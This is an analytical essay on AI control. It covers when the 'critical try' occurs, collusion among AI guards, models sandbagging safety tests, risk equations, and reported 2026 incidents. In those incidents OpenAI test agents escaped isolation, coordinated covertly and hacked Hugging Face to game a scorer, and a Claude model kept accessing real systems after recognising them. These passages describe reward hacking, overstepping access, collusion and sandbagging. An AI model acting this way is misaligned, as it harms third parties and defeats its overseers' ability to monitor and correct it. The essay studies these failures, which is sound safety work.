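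Trusting an AI too early can also bring the critical try forward. Suppose the developer with strong safeguards is so impressed by Model 3's good behavior that it switches them off. Model 3 could not have beaten those safeguards, but it can easily beat the world's ordinary defenses. The developer therefore depends on Model 3's motives, one model sooner than it had to depend on any model's.

The difference between feasible and actual safeguards matters now to the companies building the strongest models. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety organization FAR.AI on a conference it held with Redwood Research that April, describes the leading companies as actively putting control into practice. The 200 attendees spent much of their time working out what the field had built and what was still missing.

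### Two readings of a "dangerous" level

Yudkowsky's original claim was about the first try at running an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, and "dangerous" can mean two things. On a fixed reading, a level is dangerous because of what an AI at that level can do, regardless of its safeguards, so the critical try in the example is Model 2. On a relative reading, a level is dangerous only if a misaligned AI at that level would get past the defenses it faces, so the critical try is Model 3 or Model 4, depending on the safeguards.

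MIRI's version of the list gives some support to both readings. Several details favor the relative one. Yudkowsky describes the dangerous level as one at which running an unaligned AI "kills everybody on Earth", which an AI contained by its guards would not do. His examples also depend partly on what the AI has permission or access to do, which is separate from its intelligence. Later he writes of a dangerous level of "intelligence*capability", apparently a product of the two. By capability he seems to mean something like what the AI is in a position to do, so a brilliant AI with almost no access to the world might score quite low.

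He then takes most of this back in a note to the same item, where he says that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat at any realistic level of capability, and that producing outputs people look at is probably enough to make it one. If he is right, limiting what such an AI can reach adds very little protection, and the two readings refer to nearly the same AI.

So the choice of reading matters only if some AIs would kill everyone without safeguards but can be contained with them. Yudkowsky's list leaves little room for such AIs. He describes AIs that are "passively safe" because they are weak, and he compares an AGI doing something world-changing to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the design properties that prevent it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect developers to build AIs that fit neither description, because they are strong and badly motivated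 but held in check from outside.

If there are such AIs, the two readings describe what control achieves differently, though the events are the same. On the fixed reading, Models 2 and 3 are both critical tries, but strong safeguards make them survivable, so a developer that fails to align Model 2 can try again with Model 3. On the relative reading, strong safeguards move the critical try to Model 4. The relative reading is better for most purposes, because a try that people can survive and learn from lacks the feature that made it critical. But someone who says that control does not move the critical try may only be using the fixed reading, and may still agree that control helps.

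The later distinction between Before and After leans toward the relative reading, since After begins only when AIs could actually kill everyone. But in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add a separate condition that people must also align an AI before it can resist being aligned. In the book, the AI Before is not powerful enough to kill everyone, "nor capable enough to resist our attempts to change its goals" (quoted by a participant in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

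An AI could meet one of these conditions without the other. A scheming Model 3 behind strong safeguards might be able to fake its way through retraining but unable to take over, so it would belong to neither Before nor After. Control delays the point at which an AI could kill everyone, but doesn't by itself delay the point at which an AI can hide its motives from the people who would correct them. If early useful AIs are schemers, they may well be able to hide their motives by the time developers start relying on their work.

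### One AI, or several

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith places the critical try at the first decisive strategic advantage. This definition is relative, because whether a takeover attempt would succeed depends on the obstacles it faces.

He adds that there may be no sharp moment when an AI gains a decisive advantage. An attempt to take over has some chance of success, so there may instead be a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. In the *Non-review* discussion, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly expects a long series of increasingly capable models, already in use in the world, with no clear moment at which one of them becomes the dangerous one. The discussion's opening comment replies that safety must still carry over from failures people can observe to failures that kill the observer, even if the move from one to the other is gradual.

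Both can be right. Suppose Model 3 had a 2% chance of beating the safeguards, Model 4 a 30% chance and Model 5 a 95% chance. It would be a little arbitrary to call any one of them the first critical try, but people would still have gone from relying almost wholly on safeguards to relying almost wholly on the model's motives.

The definition also leaves open how many AIs take part. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

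- *Unilateral*: one AI agent would succeed in taking over if it tried, without help from any other.
- *Coordination*: a set of AI agents would succeed if they worked together, and they are able to work together.
- *Short-term correlation*: a set of AI agents would disempower nearly everyone if they all sought power within a fairly short period, even without coordinating.
- *Long-term correlation*: the same would happen if they did so over a fairly long period.

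Each kind of advantage has its own first critical try, and the kinds differ in how many AIs have to be misaligned for disaster to occur. A unilateral advantage leads to disaster if a single agent decides to use it, whereas the others require a whole set of agents to make bad choices. A coordination advantage also requires those agents to cooperate.

Much depends on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith roughly counts AIs as the same agent if they descend from one another and want the same outcome for the world. A thousand copies of a model that all want the same future are one agent, while copies that each care only about themselves are many. He compares this to human cloning, where an altruistic person's clone counts as the same agent but a selfish person's does not.

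Control works most directly against a unilateral advantage, because the safeguards around a model are meant to stop it from succeeding alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever could. He thinks this is possible in principle if power stays widely spread and defensive technology keeps improving. It would be much harder if one AI could quickly copy or improve itself, or started out far ahead of everything else.

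### When AIs guard other AIs

The easiest way to stop one powerful AI is often to use other powerful AIs. A company might need a superhuman AI to defend its computers against a superhuman AI hacker, or to supervise an AI assistant whose work nobody understands. Carlsmith thinks it likely that, if development continues unabated, developers will eventually build an agent that only other AI agents can restrain. But if those AIs are strong enough to stop the agent, they may be strong enough to take over together with it, so removing its unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage.

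Suppose, in the five-model example, that the strong safeguards hold up to 60 only because Model 2 checks the newer models' work, and that they hold only up to 40 if Model 2 is secretly helping the AI it checks. Model 3, at 50, cannot take over alone but can with Model 2's help. The first unilateral advantage is still at Model 4, but the first coordination advantage is at Model 3. The developer has gained nothing over a rival with weak safeguards unless it can keep Models 2 and 3 from cooperating.

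The developer could instead use Model 1 as the checker, since it is too weak to scheme competently. But if Model 1 misses so much that the safeguards hold only up to 45, Model 3 beats them without any help. The developer then has no checker that is both trustworthy and good enough. Using a second copy of Model 3 may be no better, because if both copies pursue the same outcome, Carlsmith counts them as a single agent, which would be checking its own work.

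Carlsmith points out that having AIs guard other AIs gives them a coordination advantage only if they are able to coordinate, and they may have no private way to communicate. Redwood Research notes that each AI may be unsure which others are on its side, and that the others may have different long-run goals. Two AIs that separately work out equally good plans for taking over could still fail because they chose different ones. People, ordinary software whose properties they can verify, and AIs that don't pursue goals of their own could also do some of the guarding.

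These limits are more convincing for AIs of roughly human ability than for much stronger ones. In a later essay on controlling AIs' options, Carlsmith considers using untrusted superintelligences to oversee one another, and calls it "an extremely dicey game". The original problem was that a superintelligence might take over in a way people could neither foresee nor notice, and its collusion with its overseers might be just as hard to foresee or notice. He thinks restricting what AIs can do is most promising for earlier systems, and that by the time anyone builds full superintelligence, people will probably also need a mature science of shaping AIs' motives.

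Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in a footnote to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, where they say that people would also get only one shot at having several superintelligences police each other. Carlsmith is more hopeful about weaker systems, but he would not dispute this. He counts possible collusion among the things that could make a takeover succeed, so on his definition the critical try arrives as soon as the AIs serving as guards could join a takeover.

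### Trouble without a plot

Preventing AIs from communicating does not help if they don't need to communicate. In a short-term correlation, many AIs seize power at about the same time because something has changed the incentives for all of them. Carlsmith suggests the trigger could be a war or natural disaster, when attempts are more likely to succeed, or a visible attempt by one AI that leads others to join in or grab something for themselves. Such a coincidence would be unlikely at the very same moment but is much easier to imagine over a few days or weeks. A commenter on his essay adds that practically any outside event could serve as a signal for many AIs to start.

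Control may give less protection against several rogue AIs than tests of a single AI suggest. Safeguards usually depend on scarce resources, such as the attention of people who can judge whether an action is harmful. A company that could comfortably deal with one rogue AI might not be able to deal with fifty in the same week, so it would need to test for that too.

A long-term correlation is easier to prevent. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and spreading through server farms in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before they face the second. Safeguards inside a company reduce the number of escapes, but people outside it have to notice the AIs that do escape and shut them down. Redwood Research hopes useful AIs will speed up this work.

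Some large groups of people already have something like these advantages. They could perhaps take over the world if all their members tried, though no individual could do so without the cooperation of others. Carlsmith asks, without answering, how much of our comfort with this comes from trusting those people's motives, how much comes from other things, and whether those other things would hold for AIs. One difference is that many of the AIs in use at any time will probably be copies of each other, which people in a large group can't be.

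Another commenter on the same essay thinks that even four kinds of advantage are too few, because people could lose meaningful control before any AI or group of AIs could take it. The commenter defines a critical try as a decision to start a new process that people are unlikely to stop, because they can't or won't, and that greatly raises the chance of disaster if it goes badly. In the commenter's example, which is close to the control plan itself, a company gets a tenfold speedup in research from AI assistants that it can control individually, but it may have no way to control the whole system of people and AIs that results.

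This worry is reasonable, and safeguards that stop individual AIs from misbehaving wouldn't address it. But it is separate from the critical try that control is meant to postpone, which concerns AIs that deliberately seek power. A company could handle that problem well and still handle everything else badly.

### Bets on incapacity

Carlsmith's most general point is that any action that relies on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if disaster would follow from its being false. This applies well beyond AI. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, the physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Carlsmith's example is a version of that test in which Bethe was less sure of his calculations. Everyone on Earth would have been relying on the answer, although the danger did not depend on anyone's motives.

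The same goes for claims that an AI is *unable* to do something. Carlsmith expects the case that AI systems are safe, especially in the near term, to rest heavily on such claims. Anyone who relies on one to avoid disaster is making a critical try with respect to that claim. In *Option control* (2024), he applies this to safeguards. If you put an AI somewhere and count on restrictions to prevent a takeover, you face a first critical try on whether the restrictions work.

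Control therefore replaces a bet on a model's motives with a series of bets that the model can't beat the safeguards. The developer in the example makes this bet when it runs Model 2, again when it runs the stronger Model 3, and again whenever it changes the safeguards or gives a model new work. Each time, it assumes that its red team found the best attack, that the model didn't hide its abilities from the testers, that the checkers it trusts are as harmless as they seem, and that its staff will follow the rules even when they are busy.

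On the relative reading, Model 2, the earliest candidate, isn't a critical try for alignment, because people would survive if it were misaligned. But it is the first model with which the developer stakes everything on a safeguard. Control therefore delays the first critical try for alignment but adds one for safeguards, which a developer who never built Model 2 would not have faced.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the two bets compare. The bet that the AI can't take over is easier to test than the bet on its motives. *Option control* adds that developers who rely on the AI's motives must eventually give it a real chance to take over, while those who rely on restrictions never have to.

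A bet on motives has the advantage that people may win it without achieving anything, even though the word "try" suggests a feat that somebody has to perform correctly. Carlsmith points out that scheming might simply not arise from the way developers train AIs. A developer who ran Model 4 without knowing how to prevent scheming would then have taken a reckless risk and come to no harm. A bet on incapacity could turn out the same way, because the model might be worse at attacking than anyone feared. In both cases, the developer needs good reason to believe the assumption, even if it happens to be true.

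A company that could safely wait would avoid both bets by not running the AI. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* notes that many people who worry about AI would prefer that nobody build or deploy a very capable AI that might be dangerously misaligned. The essay favors cautious assumptions about what such an AI would do, but argues that "we have to be non-conservative somewhere in our planning" or there would be no planning to do. That is true for anyone who is going to run the AI, but it isn't a reason to run it. Control makes most sense for a developer who can't wait, or who expects that others won't wait.

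### Passing the threshold without noticing

Carlsmith's worry that the critical try may pass unnoticed is more serious when control measures are counted, because the ability to sabotage the tests can itself make an AI uncontrollable. AXRP's interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024) covers "unpredictably uncontrollable AI" as a separate topic.

Suppose the developer with strong safeguards tests Model 4, whose real strength is 70. The safeguards hold only up to 60, so an accurate result would lead the developer not to run the model. But if Model 4 deliberately does badly and scores 55, the developer concludes that the safeguards are sufficient and runs it. A model whose real strength is 55 would get the same score, so the developer can't tell from the score alone which of the two it has.

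One remedy is to leave a margin for deception. If the developer refused to run any model that scored above 40, Model 4 would have to hide at least 30 points of its strength to pass. But Model 3, which scores 50 without hiding anything, would also fail, even though the safeguards would have held it. A large enough margin can rule out the useful AIs that were the reason for the strategy.

A better remedy is to start measuring before an AI can deceive anyone. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests during training, for example each time effective compute has grown fourfold, with enough margin to cover the growth expected before the next test. This also partly addresses the risk that training or even testing a schemer is dangerous. In the example, the first three models scored 10, 30 and 50. A developer who extended the line would expect Model 4 to score about 70 and would have good reason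 to be suspicious of a score of 55.

This works only if progress is fairly regular. After a change in training methods, nobody may know what score to expect. A disappointing result could also mean that progress has slowed, and a company that badly wants to release its model will be tempted to accept that innocent explanation.

The absence of a disaster also doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Suppose the developer with weak safeguards in the example runs Models 3 and 4, and nothing happens. Both models may have been aligned, or one may have been misaligned and waiting for a better opportunity. In either case, neither model tested the safeguards, but the developer may count each month without an incident as evidence that they are working.

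Redwood Research hopes that uncontrollability will be a clearer line for companies to stop at than some other standards, because people can test for control. That seems right for models well below the line, where the tests are still reliable. The tests are less helpful close to the line, because an AI that has crossed it may get the same score as one that hasn't. A developer would therefore do better to decide in advance to stop at a lower level, where its tests are still reliable, than to continue until a test shows that control has failed.

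## Must control fail before a misaligned AI can cause catastrophe?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research claim that if a developer relies on control as well as alignment, a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only after both have failed. This is true almost by definition, because a developer whose scheming AI causes a catastrophe didn't have control, however many safeguards it had. The claim doesn't establish how likely control is to fail or what would cause it to. Control can fail even if the AI isn't extraordinarily capable. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that AIs they could probably have contained had broken into other organizations' computers.

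### Multiplying the two failures

Written as an equation, the claim is

risk = P(scheming) × P(control fails given scheming)

where P stands for probability, and control "fails" if the AI goes on to cause a catastrophe. The words "given scheming" matter. It would be a mistake to multiply the chance of bad motives by the chance that safeguards fail in general, unless the two had nothing to do with each other. They probably do. A company that is careless about its AI's motives is likely to be careless about safeguards too, and an AI clever enough to scheme well is also better at getting past them.

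Nobody knows how likely a developer's new AI is to be a schemer, but suppose the chance is 30%. The developer tests its safeguards and estimates that a scheming AI would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 30% of 1%, or 0.3%.

Redwood Research's correction for faulty tests would raise the measured failure rate from 1% to between 5% and 20%, and the overall risk to between 1.5% and 6%. Most of the risk in this example therefore comes from possible faults in the test.

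The correction is a judgment and could easily be off by a large factor. But if it is roughly right, control alone will often not be enough. To reduce the overall risk to 1% when the chance of scheming is 30%, a developer would need control to fail only about 3% of the time, which is better than the best case in Redwood Research's range. The developer could instead make scheming less likely. The chance of scheming would have to fall to 20% if control fails 5% of the time, or to 5% if control fails 20% of the time. A third option is to require the AI to pass a far more cautious test. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect transformatively useful AIs to be too capable to pass, though some earlier AIs might.

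Halving either factor halves the risk, so a developer should work on whichever is easier to halve. In 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought the control factor was easier. They would have put the better team in charge of control if a company had two teams, one much more competent than the other, and wanted to reduce the risk over the following eight years. Someone who thinks that AIs will hardly ever scheme, or that developers will learn to prevent scheming, will expect control to add little. Yudkowsky is close to a different objection, which is that safeguards would fail against any AI worth worrying about, so control would achieve nothing.

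Past the uncontrollable threshold, there is little left to disagree about. As an AI's abilities outgrow the best feasible safeguards, the second factor approaches one, and the equation shrinks to

risk ≈ P(scheming)

In the example, the risk rises from at most 6% to about 30%, although the AI's motives are no worse. The second factor might be lower for an AI that is uncontrollable only because nobody can trust the tests, but its developer would have no good reason to rely on that.

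### Several generations

So far the example has covered one AI, but a developer who spends some time in the gap will probably build several. Suppose it builds four generations, which is again an assumption, and that each carries the same 1.5% to 6% risk. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the risk from one generation. This comes to about 6% to 22%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that either every generation would end in catastrophe or none would, the risk stays at 1.5% to 6%. An intermediate case is also worth working out, in which the four generations either all scheme or all don't, but the safeguards get a fresh chance to fail each time.

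| | Control fails 5% of the time | Control fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One generation | 1.5% | 6% |
| Four, everything independent | 5.9% | 22% |
| Four, all scheme or none do | 5.6% | 18% |
| Four, everything perfectly correlated | 1.5% | 6% |

The intermediate case may be the most realistic of the three. Developers tend to train each model much as they trained the last, so if their methods produce one schemer, they will probably produce more. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say an ideal estimate would give a probability to each *set* of models that might be scheming, such as every model above a certain capability level, but they know of no principled way to do this. They suggest assuming that every model that could plausibly be a schemer is one, and then asking whether people would still be safe.

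Control failures are probably somewhat correlated too. A red team that misses an attack on one model may miss it again on the next, and a company's bad habits can persist across several models. But each generation brings new abilities and equipment, which can go wrong in new ways.

All four rows are optimistic in one respect, since the second factor stays constant while the AIs improve. Unless safeguards improve as fast, the factor will rise with each generation. If the fourth generation were uncontrollable, the total would be at least 30% no matter how well the first three had gone.

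### Four ways for control to fail

A scheming AI can get past its developer for several quite different reasons:

- The AI is too capable for any feasible safeguards.
- The developer has good enough safeguards but hasn't applied them to this AI, or to this part of its work.
- The developer has applied them but set them up wrongly.
- The people in charge have stopped paying attention, or they see a warning and don't act on it.

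Only the first of these requires uncontrollable AI. The others can happen with the first AI that is dangerous at all, and better research on safeguards won't prevent them if the developer doesn't use it.

Redwood Research's 5% to 20% allows for errors in testing. It doesn't obviously allow for a developer that tests one arrangement and then runs another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a schemer will at some point find itself running without its safeguards, and that it would then be sure to succeed. If the safeguards fail 5% of the time when they are in place, the second factor is

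(90% × 5%) + (10% × 100%) = 14.5%

The overall risk in the example nearly triples, from 1.5% to about 4.4%, and most of it now doesn't depend on how good the safeguards are. The 10% is invented, but the real figure could be high even at a company that guards nearly everything, because a schemer can wait until it isn't being watched. Watching 99% of what an AI does removes less than 99% of the risk if the AI can recognize the other 1%.

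### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest known failure of containment began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could hack. The test environments were meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The model mainly responsible was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

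OpenAI invited in three outside investigators: Wijk and Cotra from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, each a running copy of a model working on its own task, found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

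OpenAI blames both the models' behavior and its own safeguards. The agents cheated, would not give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. An earlier training run that contributed to the research model had also rewarded similar cheating, which became more common during the run.

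The missing safeguards are more relevant to the second factor. OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought in most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It has since concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate technical report, OpenAI adds that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the behavior as unsafe. If so, OpenAI was not controlling agents that it could have controlled.

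People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier episode was. They fixed what they took to be a security problem and let the tests resume, and within days the agents had a new way to communicate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

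The escape also happened partly because the agents were more capable than OpenAI expected. OpenAI had tested the isolated environments, but the agents got out by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about. Control is supposed to survive the loss of one safeguard, but the remaining safeguards were insufficient.

There are two reasons to be careful with OpenAI's statement that its monitors would have caught the agents. OpenAI was judging the monitors it had in August, and during its investigation it had used hindsight to make them better at spotting this kind of behavior. The agents also wrote quite freely about what they were doing, which a schemer would try to avoid.

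In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the same kind of misbehavior could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is little evidence for control, because it measures how often a model *tries* to break in. Better instructions may well discourage a model that cheats because it is overeager, but there is no reason to expect them to discourage a schemer.

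### Anthropic's three organizations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another leading developer, to review 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

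The machines in these tests were never isolated from the internet, so no isolation failed. They had live access because Anthropic and the outside partner that supplied the test environments had misunderstood each other. Claude had been told that the machines had no access. While looking for a fictional company to attack, it found real ones and mostly took them for part of the exercise. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked all of this, but it had left them off to measure what the underlying models could do.

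Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is fair for most of what happened, but not quite all of it. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real and did not stop. A newer research model stopped when it realized this. Anthropic sensibly declines to conclude much from so few cases.

Models accidentally reached real systems while trying to follow instructions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It would be wrong to use this rate as an estimate of the second factor, because a schemer that discovered an open connection would have had a reason to use it every time.

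### What the agents were after

None of this was an attempt to take over. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents' work. Many agents had impossible tasks and wanted to make it look as if they had solved them. They hoped to find clues about the grading in Hugging Face's systems. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, about 60 seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

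The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so breaking into another company for several days had no effect on the agents' scores.

This is nearly the reverse of scheming, since the agents behaved badly in a test to pass it. They often reasoned about how to get around automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

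The agents' conduct was still worse than ordinary cheating. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. OpenAI noticed that others had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. People worried about misaligned AI have long predicted that it would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and here the goal of a good test score was enough to cause this.

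The finding on motive is also less certain than the figures make it look. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. They didn't have time to check the counts of motives carefully. The AI agents they used ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their inquiry did not cover whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

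### A schemer in the same position

We can't estimate the second factor from these incidents, because the AIs involved weren't scheming or trying to cause a catastrophe. But the incidents do show that mundane control failures happen at leading companies. OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring or followed up on a warning, and Anthropic had relied on isolation that wasn't in place.

A schemer in the position of OpenAI's agents would have had eleven days of internet access before it was exposed. The agents regained access on July 8, and the alert that exposed them came on July 19. In between, they also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Their attack on Hugging Face faded on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably for some unrelated technical reason, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's safeguards did not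 end the attack. At Anthropic, the earliest break-in dated from April, and nobody noticed until late July. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either. Nobody has shown that these models were capable of causing a catastrophe, so it doesn't follow that a schemer would have caused one, but a more capable AI would have had just as much time to act.

Both companies were caught off guard during testing, which is a problem for control. In 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris considered the objection that testing a dangerous AI might itself be dangerous, and replied that a developer could make the tests much safer than ordinary use. They may be right, but in July ordinary use was safer than testing, because the released products had safeguards that the tests lacked. Developers have a reason to remove safeguards when they want to know what a model can do unaided, and they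 do so with their newest models, which they understand least.

The incident also shows that failures can be correlated rather than independent. A few agents found a way out and told the others, and hundreds followed. A developer that estimates the risk from one copy of a model at a time will miss this correlation.

Failures like these are at least easier to fix than an AI that is too capable. OpenAI temporarily paused some of its training, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, it will have lowered the second factor without inventing anything, though keeping to them will be hardest after a long period without incidents.

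### Catastrophes without scheming

The equation doesn't strictly cover the agents in these incidents because they weren't schemers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge this and note that most people use "alignment" to mean more than the absence of scheming. They set aside other kinds of misalignment because those should be easier to detect in tests.

The events at OpenAI only partly support this. The cheating was obvious in the models' reasoning once OpenAI looked for it, as Redwood Research would have predicted. But OpenAI didn't search thoroughly until after the break-in, too late to help prevent it.

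Other catastrophes don't require misalignment. Someone could use an obedient AI to build a weapon or seize power, or could steal a model and run it without its safeguards. Redwood Research mentions customer misuse and deliberate tampering with an AI's training data, and expects developers to find easier ways than control to handle both. Harm could also build slowly if AIs produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, or if people lose influence over a system of many AIs that each behave acceptably.

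A fuller equation has a second term:

risk = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe given scheming) + P(no scheming) × P(catastrophe given no scheming)

In the example, the AI has a 70% chance of not being a schemer. If a non-scheming AI had a 2% chance of being involved in a catastrophe (also an invented figure), the second term would add 1.4%, almost as much as the 1.5% from scheming at the low end of Redwood Research's range.

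Control can reduce part of this second term. Safeguards strong enough to stop a schemer should usually also stop an AI that is only trying to pass a test, so for most misaligned AIs, control would still have to fail before a catastrophe. Safeguards offer much less protection against misuse by the developer, whose leaders could use a perfectly contained AI to do something terrible.

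## How long could useful AI remain controllable?

Developers could build useful AI before uncontrollable AI and still get little use out of it. They have to set up safeguards, put the AIs to work and act on what they learn before somebody builds an AI that no safeguards can contain. How long they will have depends on the technology and on whether they choose to hurry.

### Estimates from 2024

Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimated that the window might last only six months or a year if companies developed AI as fast as possible, but they did not explain how they reached that estimate. The window's length would depend on how wide the gap is and how much the newly useful AIs speed up work on their successors.

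Their more hopeful estimate, of at least several years, assumes that developers could build stronger AI but choose not to. It doesn't require progress to be naturally slow, but it does depend on the developers' willingness to stop and on what their rivals do.

Redwood Research also expects that, by default, one to three years will pass between a small group of leading developers reaching transformatively useful AI and others starting to create large risks of their own. Yudkowsky guesses a similar gap of two years, but his runs from when the first developer is able to destroy the world to when five others are.

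Suppose the leaders reach useful AI in January 2028 and could build an uncontrollable AI by September, while nobody else could do so before January 2030. The window between useful and uncontrollable AI is eight months if the leaders race, and two years if they all stop before building the uncontrollable AI. But a single leader that keeps going can cut the window back to eight months, and a rival that steals the leaders' work could also shorten it.

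### How much research fits in the window?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that developers who already have useful AI would gain less than one might expect from a much stronger one. Before the AIs can do much, people have to set up the control scheme and other safety measures, and a cleverer AI does not shorten that. The time needed is

time = set-up time + (research needed ÷ speed-up)

Their example assumes that set-up takes three months and that a whole company, working without AI, would need 30 years of research to make all earlier safety work obsolete. An AI that makes research 30 times faster does this in a year, for a total of 15 months. An AI that makes it 3,000 times faster does it in about four days, for a total of three months and four days. The second AI does the research a hundred times faster than the first, but it shortens the whole project by less than a factor of five. This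 is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can never save more than the time that part took.

The argument works as a case against rushing to build superintelligence, but by its own numbers the stronger AI saves nearly a year, which may be the whole window. With 30-fold AI, a six-month window leaves three months after set-up, enough for 7.5 years' worth of research. A twelve-month window leaves enough time for 22.5 years' worth. The plan in the example needs 30 years' worth, so it doesn't fit into the window that its authors feared. It fits into a lead of one to three years only if the lead lasts at least 15 months.

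Both the 30 years and the 30-fold speed-up are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Research needed without AI | 10-fold speed-up | 30-fold speed-up | 3,000-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 7 months | 3 months and 1 day |
| 30 years | 39 months | 15 months | 3 months and 4 days |
| 100 years | 123 months | 43 months | 3 months and 12 days |

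If the AIs are only a third as helpful as hoped, or the problem is about three times as hard, the project takes more than three years. If the problem is easy, even a 10-fold speed-up is enough.

The formula also assumes that AI speeds up all of the research equally. Suppose a tenth of those 30 years consisted of work that nobody could speed up, such as experiments with a fixed duration. The total would be a little over four years at 30-fold speed and more than three at 3,000-fold speed. That further weakens the case for a stronger AI, but it also makes the plan much slower. Developers have the most influence over the set-up time, because they could do much of that work before useful AI exists.

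### From a gap in capability to a window in time

To estimate the window, we would need to know how wide the gap is and how fast AI is crossing it. There is decent evidence about the speed. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes.

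Suppose, purely for illustration, that three doublings of the time horizon separated the first useful AI from the first uncontrollable one, so that the second could handle tasks eight times as long. Then

window = number of doublings × doubling time

With a doubling time of four months, the window is 12 months. With a doubling time of seven months, it is 21.

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) describes the same change as growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer grow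 so much faster than the rest.

These estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Three doublings would take almost eleven months at the old rate and less than nine at the new one. Estimates for individual models changed much more. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level.

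The calculation is still useful in reverse. At four months per doubling, a window of six months to a year corresponds to a gap of one and a half to three doublings. Anyone who expects a longer window has to think that the gap is wider or that progress will slow down.

### Task length does not measure controllability

Nobody knows how many doublings of the time horizon separate useful, controllable AI from uncontrollable AI, and the time horizon wasn't designed to measure this. An AI that works on a task for a month could be easy to contain if its checkers can follow every step, while another could be uncontrollable because of something it can do in a few seconds that nobody understands. Better checkers also raise the threshold at which AI becomes uncontrollable, and a chart of the AI's performance doesn't show that change.

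An AI's ability to work things out without writing its reasoning down matters more for control. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, on tasks it must answer without a written chain of thought. The estimate can't be more exact because Astra came close to the top of the test.

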